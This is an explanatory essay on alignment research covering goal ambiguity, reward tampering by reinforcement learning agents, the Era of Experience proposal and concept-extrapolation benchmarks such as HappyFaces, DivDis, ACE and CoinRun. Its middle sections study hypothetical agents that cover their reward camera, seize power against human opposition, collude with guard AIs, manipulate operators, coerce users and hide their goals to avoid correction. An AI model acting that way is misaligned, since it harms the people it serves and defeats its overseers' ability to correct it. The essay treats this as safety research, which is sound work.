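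Suppose that the system devotes a share x of its resources to making people happy and the remaining 1 − x to making videos. Let w be the weight it gives to R1, between 0 and 1, and suppose that success at each goal is proportional to the resources spent on it. The system then maximises

w log x + (1 − w) log(1 − x).

At the maximum, moving a little more of the resources from one goal to the other makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

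w/x − (1 − w)/(1 − x) = 0, which gives x = w.

R1 receives a share of the resources equal to its weight. Without the logarithms, the system would maximise wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) and put everything into the goal with the larger weight, so a weight of 49% would leave people with nothing.

The logarithm has a second advantage. The material that supports one person might store millions of videos, so a plain sum of people and videos would heavily favour videos. The logarithm turns that factor into a constant that is added to the total whatever the system does, so the division of resources stays at w.

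How good the result is depends on w. One per cent of the resources of a galaxy-wide civilisation would be far more than humanity has today. But if the system takes w from the constructed example, starting from equal priors, w is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That fraction of the Earth's mass is about the mass of a single virus. Adding more candidates doesn't help, because the same calculation gives each goal a share equal to its weight. A thousand equally weighted candidates would leave R1 with a thousandth of the resources, not counting the shares of any rivals that also happen to benefit people.

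The designers could ignore the evidence and give R1 a generous weight by hand. But they would have to recognise R1 among the candidates, and if they could do that, they could simply choose it. Armstrong agrees that choosing the right goal from the list would be the easy part. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting it onto the list, and that designers would already be in a very good position if their system were unsure only whether its goal was happy humans or videos of happy humans. At present a human can tell the system which is correct. He regards this as a stopgap that works only for systems much less capable than people and will eventually fail.

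### Extrapolations that reverse

The calculation assumes that the two goals compete only for resources, but Filan raised a case in which they conflict directly. Suppose he wants his bank balance to be high. One extrapolation is that he will always want this. Another is that he will want it only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows every day, reaches a certain length, and that he will then want a low balance. Both fit everything he has ever done, because the blockchain has not reached that length yet.

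Once it does, there is nothing to divide. If one extrapolation values a balance of b at b and the other values it at −b, the weighted sum is

wb − (1 − w)b = (2w − 1)b,

which is zero when the weights are equal. Filan gave the same argument for human happiness. If a system averages the hypothesis that people will value it tomorrow with the hypothesis that they will value its opposite, it ends up indifferent to whether anyone is happy. The blockchain is only a convenient example, since some new feature appears in the world every day and a reversal could depend on any of them.

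Armstrong accepted part of this. He said his way of combining goals was a placeholder for a fuller method and doesn't really work for goals that are strictly opposed. A system can combine human flourishing with a desire for paperclips and produce plenty of both, but it can't do this with flourishing and a desire for extreme suffering.

He also thought that a system should ignore reversals for which it has no evidence. If Filan meant to turn against his savings on a certain date, he would probably have said so or shown some sign of it. Armstrong compared the case to "grue", an invented colour in a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the ones dug up after that date to be blue.

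Filan asked how a programmer would put this into a system. Armstrong said the system could score each extrapolation on several criteria and choose the one with the best total. One criterion is simplicity, which counts against a goal with an unexplained reversal, although he did not want to rely on simplicity alone. Another is similarity to human values in general, which don't reverse like this, so a reversal in any one of them would be surprising. A third is people's preferences about their own preferences, since people would mostly say that they don't want their values to flip when a blockchain gets longer.

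Armstrong's least convincing answer was that odd extrapolations cancel out, because for every one that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. Multipliers of −1 and 2 average 0.5, so a system that weighted the two equally would still favour happiness, but only half as much. It would also need a reason to weight them equally. When Filan pressed him on this, Armstrong replied that ordinary induction has the same problem, since nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Filan pointed out that induction works by using a prior, and so they both arrived at a prior over concepts.

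Armstrong doesn't mind if the designers' own values enter through that prior. He gave the example of a clickbait filter that treats any list article as suspicious. Clickbait is by definition bad for the people it attracts, so the rule contains a value judgment, even if its programmer never thought of it that way. A rule against unexplained reversals would be similar, and engineers could test whether it improved the results.

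That is a reasonable reply about the blockchain, which hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. But Filan had also mentioned a world in which something has switched off everyone's consciousness, and that new feature would matter enormously. A system that still valued cheerful-looking people exactly as before would be making a terrible mistake. A rule against sudden changes would need an exception for this case, and the designers can't write one without some idea of which features people care about.

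### Giving value to a concept

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI that learns the way the brain does, has proposed setting the goal directly instead of inferring it from scores. By the time a system understands human language, it will have learned the concept "human flourishing", because it needs the concept to follow what people say. Engineers would find the pattern of activity inside the system that corresponds to this concept, then edit the system to give that pattern a very high value and everything else a value of zero.

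Byrnes bases this on a simplified picture of the brain in which one part produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a good or bad value. He imagines a person who comes to love the moon after hearing their greatest hero say it is wonderful. Plans that involve the moon now appeal to this person, and the idea of a villain blowing it up horrifies them. In the same way, a system that values flourishing should like plans that lead to it.

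This directly addresses one form of wireheading, in which the system alters itself to believe that people are flourishing when they aren't. The system would judge that plan by its current values and reject it, because people would not actually be flourishing. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not deal with the villain by taping a white paper disc to the ceiling and learning to call it the moon.

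A commenter replied that people do this kind of thing constantly. Someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one may sincerely try to care about happiness, but in practice can only care about the curve of the lips. Byrnes disagreed that people can value only what they perceive, since he can care about creatures too far away for anyone ever to observe. But the commenter's point was about a person's concept of what they value. Someone whose concept of the moon is a paper disc will protect the disc. They will also resist correction, because they judge any proposed change by the values they already have, whether those values are good or bad.

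It therefore matters a great deal whether the engineers have found the right pattern, which raises R2 again. One way to find it is to play the system YouTube videos and note what becomes active when somebody says "human flourishing". Byrnes acknowledges that the engineers might instead pick out the concept of a person saying those words, or of a person saying them in a YouTube video. He would have them study when the pattern is active and what it connects to before relying on it. He also thinks the system may need some training in a robot body, so that it treats the world as real and videos as not real.

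He chose flourishing partly because videos can show it. Giving high value instead to the system's concept of being helpful and accepting correction would be harder. To find the pattern for that concept, the engineers would have to observe the system being sincerely helpful, and it might behave the same way if it were only pretending.

Even with the right concept, the plan could fail in several ways. The engineers have to make the change after the system understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to stop them. A system that values only flourishing may neglect to recharge its batteries, so in practice it would also have to learn to value useful habits, and it might later come to prefer some of these to flourishing. It might prevent people from changing themselves in ways they would welcome, because the results no longer resemble the humans it learned about. As it learns more,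 its concept of flourishing may also split, as the concept of temperature did. Byrnes has no method for controlling which part it would then keep, and would hope for the best. He considers the proposal mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future, though he has no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

His later work puts more emphasis on where a system's values come from. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), a revision of his main essay series, makes the design of reward functions a research priority. It also expands his criticism of relying only on interpretability, the study of what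 a system's internal activity represents. His flourishing proposal depends on interpretability to distinguish people who flourish from people who talk about flourishing on video.

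## An agent rewarded by a number on a screen

A system that learns from videos has only the evidence its engineers supply, but a reinforcement learning agent also acts, so it can produce its own. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne considered what a very capable agent would do with this ability.

The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn for itself which actions raise the number.

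The box's number is always accurate, so the outcome can't be due to a badly chosen measure, as it can with Hibbard's smile recogniser. The engineers know exactly how good the world is and only have to get that information into a computer. They might prefer to tell the agent to make the world better, but in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he has seen no convincing proposal for turning such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Agents built on language models do now follow written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, which also reached them through a measurement channel.

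### The box model and the camera model

The agent can explain its past rewards with at least two models. In the box model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the camera model, it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe an experiment that distinguishes the box model, in which the reward is the number on the box, from the camera model, in which it is the number the camera sees. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box reads 0.6 and the paper reads 1, the box model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which shows that the box model's prediction was false, so it starts maximising the number the camera sees.

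The result was inevitable, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. Whenever the number on the box differs from the number the camera sees, the reward will match what the camera sees. There are also alternatives to the camera model, such as the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the wire leading from the digit-reading program. An experiment that interfered with the program would support the wire hypothesis. Each such experiment moves the agent's goal further from the state of the world and closer to its own circuits.

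The taxi's learner had no doubt that its reward was for delivering passengers until the receiver happened to fail. This agent causes the failure deliberately. A reason to find out which model is correct is enough to make it do so, even if it had no prior wish to cheat.

### When the experiment is worth its cost

A constructed example shows when the agent has such a reason. Suppose that the box reads b, that the agent expects to act for T more steps, and that it gives the camera model a probability of p. If the camera model is correct, the agent can show the camera a 1 from now on and gain an extra 1 − b at every step. If the experiment costs c in lost reward, it is worth doing when

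p × (1 − b) × T > c.

Suppose b is 0.6 and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the experiment, so c is also 0.6. An agent that assigns the camera model a 1% probability should run the experiment if it has more than 150 steps left. If it considers the camera model a billion times less likely than the box model, it needs about 1.5 billion steps, which is nearly 48 years at one step a second. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards should not run the experiment in either case.

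The calculation assumes that nobody will stop the agent from covering the camera afterwards. Cohen and his colleagues need further assumptions to deal with that. In the interview, Cohen sets out six in all:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin by considering the box model far more plausible than the camera model.
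4. Experiments cost it relatively little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent will interfere with its reward. The last two imply that this would be catastrophic. If the agent just covered the camera, people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would collect less reward over the long term. It therefore does best to take power first. Even then, it can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera. After cutting that risk from one in a million to one in ten million, it still has a reason to spend more energy cutting it further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would be competing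 with it for all the usable energy on Earth.

Cohen thinks adding other AI systems as guards doesn't help much. If the guards also want reward, the most capable agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

An agent too weak to win such a contest has good reason to behave, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what a stronger agent would do. This makes the argument hard to test in advance, though its assumptions are easier to examine.

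### Agents that would leave the camera alone

A chess program probably doesn't satisfy the assumption about plausibility. The model "I get reward for winning" is very simple. In the alternative model, the program is on a planet where a computer is simulating a chess game and could be made to report a false win. This model is so much more complex that a rational program would spend no time on it. The simpler model loses its advantage when an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, because the camera model then adds very little complexity.

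Engineers can also make experiments less worthwhile for the agent by shortening the period it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its reward in the next hour. But the agent might be able to break the clock that ends the hour, so the designers have to estimate how long that would take.

Another of his designs puts the human operator in a sealed room with the agent, which can only display text. The agent cares about its reward only until the door opens. It might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from causing events outside the room.

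Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, designed as an exception to the assumption about rational planning. For each plan, it considers many plausible models of the world and assumes that the one predicting the least reward is correct. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict that an unprecedented plan will turn out badly, so the agent won't cover the camera to see what happens. It would presumably avoid many beneficial new plans for the same reason.

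### What feedback cannot rule out

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of the argument that does not require an agent to run experiments. He rejects the claim that reinforcement learning agents, by definition, try to seize their feedback. His concern is with how training works. Feedback counts for some models and against others, but a model that accurately describes the process producing the feedback will predict it at least as well as any other model of similar quality. No feedback can therefore count against that model, just as no set of marks could count against the hypothesis that the goal was the mark itself.

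Engineers might try to solve this by training the agent on cases in which it tampers with its circuits and is penalized. But an accurate model of the feedback process also predicts the penalty, because the penalty is feedback. Demski adds that such training leaves the agent free to manipulate the people who give the feedback.

Cohen discusses a similar proposal, in which people hold paper in front of the camera during training and press a button to say that these rewards don't count. The agent can then adopt a slightly more complicated model, in which its reward is the camera's number unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering the camera model at all.

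Demski's argument establishes less than Cohen's. It shows that feedback can't rule out the wrong model, but it doesn't show that training will select that model over another that fits equally well.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks arguments like Cohen's are wrong about what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the system wants.

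Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its own network. It uses the dispositions it has already acquired to evaluate whether to press the button. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin, so a robot that cares about putting rubbish away should leave the button alone.

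Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. Someone can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still refuse it, because they care about other things and don't want to become an addict. If reward always became the goal, knowing about the drug would make them travel across the world for it.

Turner disputes the objection that training should produce systems that want high reward because it selects for systems that get it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people care about that for its own sake. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a program earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and that goal is the one red object in view, training selects just as strongly for approaching red objects.

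#### Cohen's reply

Cohen asks his critics to stop using the word "reward" and consider an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. It can't know in advance what counts as success in the next game. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should try to do. That observation arrives through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect reward far better than any human without trying to.

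On this account, "the program wants to win at chess" and "the program believes that reward comes from winning at chess" mean the same thing. Cohen prefers the second description because it shows how strong a bias the program needs to ignore other explanations of its reward. Turner's robot has such a bias towards rubbish, and Cohen would want to know where that bias came from and whether it would last.

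He also replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people actually live, so it has had little time to adapt human desires to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can simulate many unfamiliar situations and train the agent on them in advance. This could remove dispositions that merely happened to accompany reward in the past.

#### Which systems each argument fits

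Turner limited his original argument mainly to policy-gradient methods, which train a network without requiring it to predict reward and plan for it. He accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings, would seize control of its reward and kill anyone in the way, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

Other agents do plan by predicting the reward from each course of action and choosing the one with the highest. Such an agent targets reward by design, and Cohen's argument applies to it if his assumptions hold. A LessWrong forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, credits the writer Gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is.

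Byrnes describes an arrangement between these two. The agent learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to, and uses it to judge its plans. The estimate may differ from the real reward in unfamiliar situations, which is how a person can reject an addictive drug they have never tried. Some people with alcohol problems take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to suit their values. That seems admirable in a person, but a programmer would be alarmed if an agent edited its reward function, even to protect the goals it had learned.

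In 2022 Turner argued that a system early in its training does not yet think about reward, so training cannot strengthen such thoughts. He no longer believes this about language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a system that would reliably skip the task to get reward rather than do the task for no reward. He cites experiments in which language models often exploited flawed tests but almost never rewrote their reward.

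Turner and Demski also disagree about whether the order of training matters. Turner suggests that if an AI comes to care about making diamonds before it learns about its training, later feedback may do little to make it care about reward. Demski suspects that a large neural network has all the hypotheses available from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference, though he thinks this may be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner responds that the order must sometimes matter, since an AI that cared about diamonds could switch off its own learning, after which no feedback would change it. The example supports his argument, but it also implies that an AI with bad early values could preserve them in the same way.

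### The "Era of Experience"

Much of this argument would apply to the agents that David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed building in April 2025. Silver led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that AI will learn mainly from its own actions and their results, and that human data will become much less important.

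"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to rewards based on what it calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has tried it. An agent that learns this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. The paper prefers grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after they have eaten it.

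Silver and Sutton recognise that pursuing one such signal would not give users an agent they can direct. They therefore suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, which the agent then optimises. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward to increase that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect this to let the system identify and correct misalignment with little human data.

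They point to AlphaProof, a program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. The example supports their claim about capability, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a step counter.

The proposal also comes close to meeting Cohen's assumptions. The agents act in the real world and pursue goals over months or years, so an experiment would take up only a tiny part of the time they care about. Silver and Sutton also suggest that the agents plan using a model of the world that predicts their future reward, so Turner's argument about policy-gradient methods is little reassurance here. The heart-rate monitor and the exam result play the same role as the camera, and they measure what the user wants only indirectly.

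Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning. But he thinks their plan would produce an agent that does not care whether people live or die. If its reward depends on step count, the agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on heart rate and exercise, the agent could force the user to exercise under threat of death. An AI tutor with five years to improve someone's Spanish could accumulate money and bribe the examiner. The paint shaker and the bribe are wireheading, but the forced exercise is not, because the user really does exercise.

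The user's feedback is supposed to prevent this by changing the reward. Byrnes replies that the second network can only choose among combinations of measured signals, and he expects every such combination to reward something dangerous if an agent pursues it hard enough. The agent could also raise its score by coercing the user into giving good feedback.

One commenter found the coercion example unrealistic because an AI whose values are still forming would be too weak to force people to praise it, and any attempt would earn it negative feedback. The commenter thought it would more likely learn some other stand-in for reward, which would lead it astray in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero learns early on that losing a queen is bad, yet still discovers when to sacrifice one. Humans also invented ice cream and video games, which trigger the brain's rewards effectively, though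 nobody would have found them by chance. He expects a capable agent that keeps learning to find such strategies too. The queen example is a good answer to the claim that early lessons are permanent, but an agent whose values already opposed coercion might choose never to explore it.

Byrnes doesn't expect these problems to prevent early success. Engineers can train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off and change the reward. He thinks this works until an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it, perhaps by concealing its goals. Another commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver would call alignment an ordinary engineering problem that people can solve by trial and error before AI can do irreversible damage. Byrnes replied that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution.

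He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since people's social drives achieve something similar, but nobody knows how that part of the brain works. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects the difficulty to return in full with the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language.

Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on a personal website.

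## An image classifier that cannot tell smiles from captions

In 2022 Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the problem of the happy videos into an experiment that other researchers could run. It released HappyFaces, a set of photographs of faces, each with a word written across it. In the training pictures, smiling faces always carry the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces the word SAD. A program that learns to sort these pictures could be using the expression or the word, since the labels fit both. These two readings of the labels resemble R1 and R2, except that here both features are visible in every picture.

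The program then receives an image of an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* predicts that an ordinary neural network will answer "happy", because the word is more prominent than the expression. If the engineers wanted to recognise emotions, that answer is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The company also calls it a potential example of wireheading. But the engineers might have wanted to extract text from images, in which case "sad" would be the wrong answer. Aligned AI therefore asks for a program that learns both readings and lets a person choose between them.

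### The datasets and the score

HappyFaces has three sets of pictures. The labelled set contains only the two matching combinations, smiling with HAPPY and unsmiling with SAD. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, and the program may study these pictures but gets no information about which combination each one shows. The validation set, used to measure the result, has equal numbers of all four. Aligned AI also kept back a similar test set.

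Pictures in which the word and the expression conflict are called "cross type", and their share of a dataset is called its mix rate. At a mix rate of 10%, a program with 1,000 unlabelled pictures has only 100 that could help it separate the two features. A method that succeeds at a low mix rate is therefore more impressive.

The program has to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression. Aligned AI set two targets. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the pictures correctly. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1.

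A performance of 0.75 sounds respectable but is close to chance. Suppose that both classifiers go by the word. The word classifier is then right about every validation picture. The expression classifier is right only when the expression happens to match the word, which is half the time. The average is

(1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75,

although the program has learned nothing about faces.

### How one network can learn both readings

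*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method called DivDis that can learn two readings of the same data at once. In the paper's example, a program trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand might learn to recognise either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would settle which reading is right. DivDis first finds the competing readings, then looks for a photograph like this to decide between them.

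The network has a shared main part and two or more "heads", small final layers that each give their own answer. On the labelled pictures, every head learns to predict the labels. On the unlabelled pictures, training pushes the heads towards answers that are independent of one another. With two heads, the method in effect minimises

E₁ + E₂ + λ₁I + λ₂(B₁ + B₂).

Each E measures a head's errors on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between the two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, meaning how much one answer reveals about the other. Each B measures how far a head's mix of answers departs from the mix the designers expect, which stops a head from calling every new picture happy. The designers choose λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the last two parts.

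Rewarding the heads for disagreeing, though simpler, can fail because both heads might use the same feature. One could go by the word while the other gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. Measuring mutual information would expose this, because each head's answer could still be predicted from the other's.

Suppose that the mix rate is 50% and that both words and both expressions are equally common. Two heads that both classify by the word always agree, so I is one bit. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the expression, they agree half the time, and I is zero. Training therefore favours the second pair.

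After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and a person labels a few of them. DivDis then keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds, after removing every training picture in which the bird and the background did not match. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained in the ordinary way. It also did better with four labels from the new pictures than two other methods did with 128 labels.

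DivDis has trouble when few pictures conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair of heads agrees on 90% of the pictures, and its mutual information is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The method therefore penalises the correct answer. The penalty would disappear only if the heads disagreed on half of the pictures, but the word and the expression conflict in only a tenth of them. If the first head read every word correctly, the second would have to misclassify at least 40% of the faces. The labelled pictures limit these errors, but the two parts of the objective now conflict.

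Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own method, which was unpublished at the time, and with a variant tuned for low mix rates. The best results in 2022 were a performance of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and a normalised average of 0.903 across mix rates from 0% to 30%. These scores are 70% and 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

### Disagreeing only where it is likely

Aligned AI's researchers and their co-authors later published a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). ACE also trains two heads on the same labels, but it encourages them to disagree only on the unlabelled pictures where they already disagree most. The designers supply a lower bound on the mix rate, and this bound determines the number of pictures.

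Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two heads assign to "happy" for a picture. The probability that the first head labels the picture "sad" and the second labels it "happy" is (1 − p₁)p₂, and the probability of the reverse is p₁(1 − p₂). With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a lower bound of 10%, the basic version of ACE picks the 50 pictures with the highest first product and the 50 with the highest second product. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently only on those 100. It repeats the selection as the heads change, and gradually raises the bound from zero.

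If the true mix rate is 30%, the correct pair of heads incurs no penalty, because the 100 selected pictures all conflict. If it is 5%, only 50 pictures conflict, and ACE forces the heads to disagree about at least 50 others. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair achieves the lowest possible loss as long as the lower bound holds for each kind of disagreement. With evenly balanced features, the same is true of DivDis only at a mix rate of 50%. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a third method, D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every unlabelled picture, and for which this is true only at 100%. The proof does not guarantee that ACE will find the correct pair, since a wrong pair may achieve the same loss.

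Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets whose features matched completely in training, though HappyFaces was not one of them. With a bound of 10%, ACE outperformed the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With a bound of 50%, it was the best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. On the original Waterbirds, where some training pictures break the pattern, ACE with the 50% bound correctly identified 92.8% of the birds and 90.7% of the backgrounds. DivDis identified 91.0% of the birds but only 72.9% of the backgrounds.

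The lower bound is a weakness, because the designers may not know how often the features will conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of bounds and taking the highest one that doesn't make the loss on held-out data much worse. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on real ones, but they had looked at the correct answers when they decided what counted as "much worse". The heads may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant if it doesn't hurt their performance on the labelled pictures.

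How well these methods work also depends on the feature. In a contest inspired by HappyFaces, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the faces were old or young and carried the words "old" or "young". In half of the unlabelled pictures, the word contradicted the face. That mix suits DivDis best, but DivDis scored only 64%, compared with the 50% a classifier would have scored by going only by the word. On an easier version that used hair colour instead of age, DivDis scored 97%.

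Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from the one that worked best for each method. Using the second-best network design or pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With the training data fixed, they could also choose unlabelled pictures that made one type of network succeed and another do no better than chance, or the reverse. Unlabelled pictures therefore reduce the ambiguity, but the result still depends on each network's inductive bias.

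### How many features a picture has

HappyFaces has two features to separate because its makers let exactly two vary independently. The training pictures alone do not determine this number. Suppose a program learns to label a pair of zeros "0" and a pair of ones "1". It could be using the left digit or the right digit. If later pictures show a zero beside a one, these are two features, and the program has to determine which one sets the label. If the digits always match, the distinction never affects an answer, and the pair can be treated as a single feature. But if all the training zeros were red, and some later pairs are red and others blue, the program also has to separate colour from shape.

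In their mathematics, Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled picture. This makes the problem manageable, since the program doesn't have to consider every conceivable difference, but it also means that the unlabelled pictures determine which ambiguities the program can discover. A smile involves both the mouth and the eyes. If some later photographs showed people forcing a smile with the mouth alone, "smiling" would split into two features, and two heads would no longer be enough to represent both of them and the caption.

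The obvious response is to add more heads. In a simple problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads that together covered the whole range of straight-line rules consistent with the data. But Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads in their tests, which is discouraging for a concept like happiness, with many more than two plausible readings.

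These methods also need pictures from the new situation before they can prepare for it. This is reasonable for a photo classifier, but a powerful system might first encounter a dangerous ambiguity while it is already acting. Aligned AI eventually aims to detect an ambiguity from a single picture, or even from one that the system only predicts. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes training disagreeing models without a separate set of unlabelled pictures from outside the training conditions.

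### The agent that runs past the coin

The same ambiguity affects agents that learn from reward. In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

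Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. But to include those levels, the designers had to realise that the coin's position could cause confusion.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line was in the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, which the training reward didn't specify.

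In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game of the same name. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, receiving no reward. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin.

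The researchers tested two ways to use the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two, much like Armstrong's fallback of pursuing both goals. For the other agent, a person was shown two images, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the correct goal. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, with the chosen candidate as its reward function.

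| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The first row is high because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Measured from that baseline, the gain with a single human choice was more than four times the gain from ordinary training. The agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of the levels, and the success rate doesn't show whether it died or aimed for the wrong place in those levels.

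The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary agent had no practice on the new levels, and some of the improvement may have come from that difference. But the agents' behaviour suggests that their goals differed. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back to collect the coin.

### Clustering and human choices

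One commenter on HappyFaces thought it was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by their general similarity and use the labelled pictures to identify the two groups in which the word and the face match. The remaining two groups can be divided between "happy" and "sad" in two ways, which give the two classifiers. The commenter didn't expect this basic version to win, because its first step ignores the labels. They suggested a specialised clustering method that uses them.

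This is a fair description of HappyFaces, where people created the four groups. It fits ordinary photographs less well, since a program could group those by age, lighting or background. The labels rule out any feature that does not predict them. The commenter also pointed out that if general clustering performed badly, two classifiers might be too few.

Another reader asked how the organisers would stop contestants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The organisers said they would ask people not to, because cropping relies on a person's own knowledge of the features. It is hard to decide which methods rely on that knowledge too much. A commenter on EffiSciences' contest announcement asked whether picking out the parts of an existing network that respond to faces, and training a classifier on those, would count as labelling by hand.

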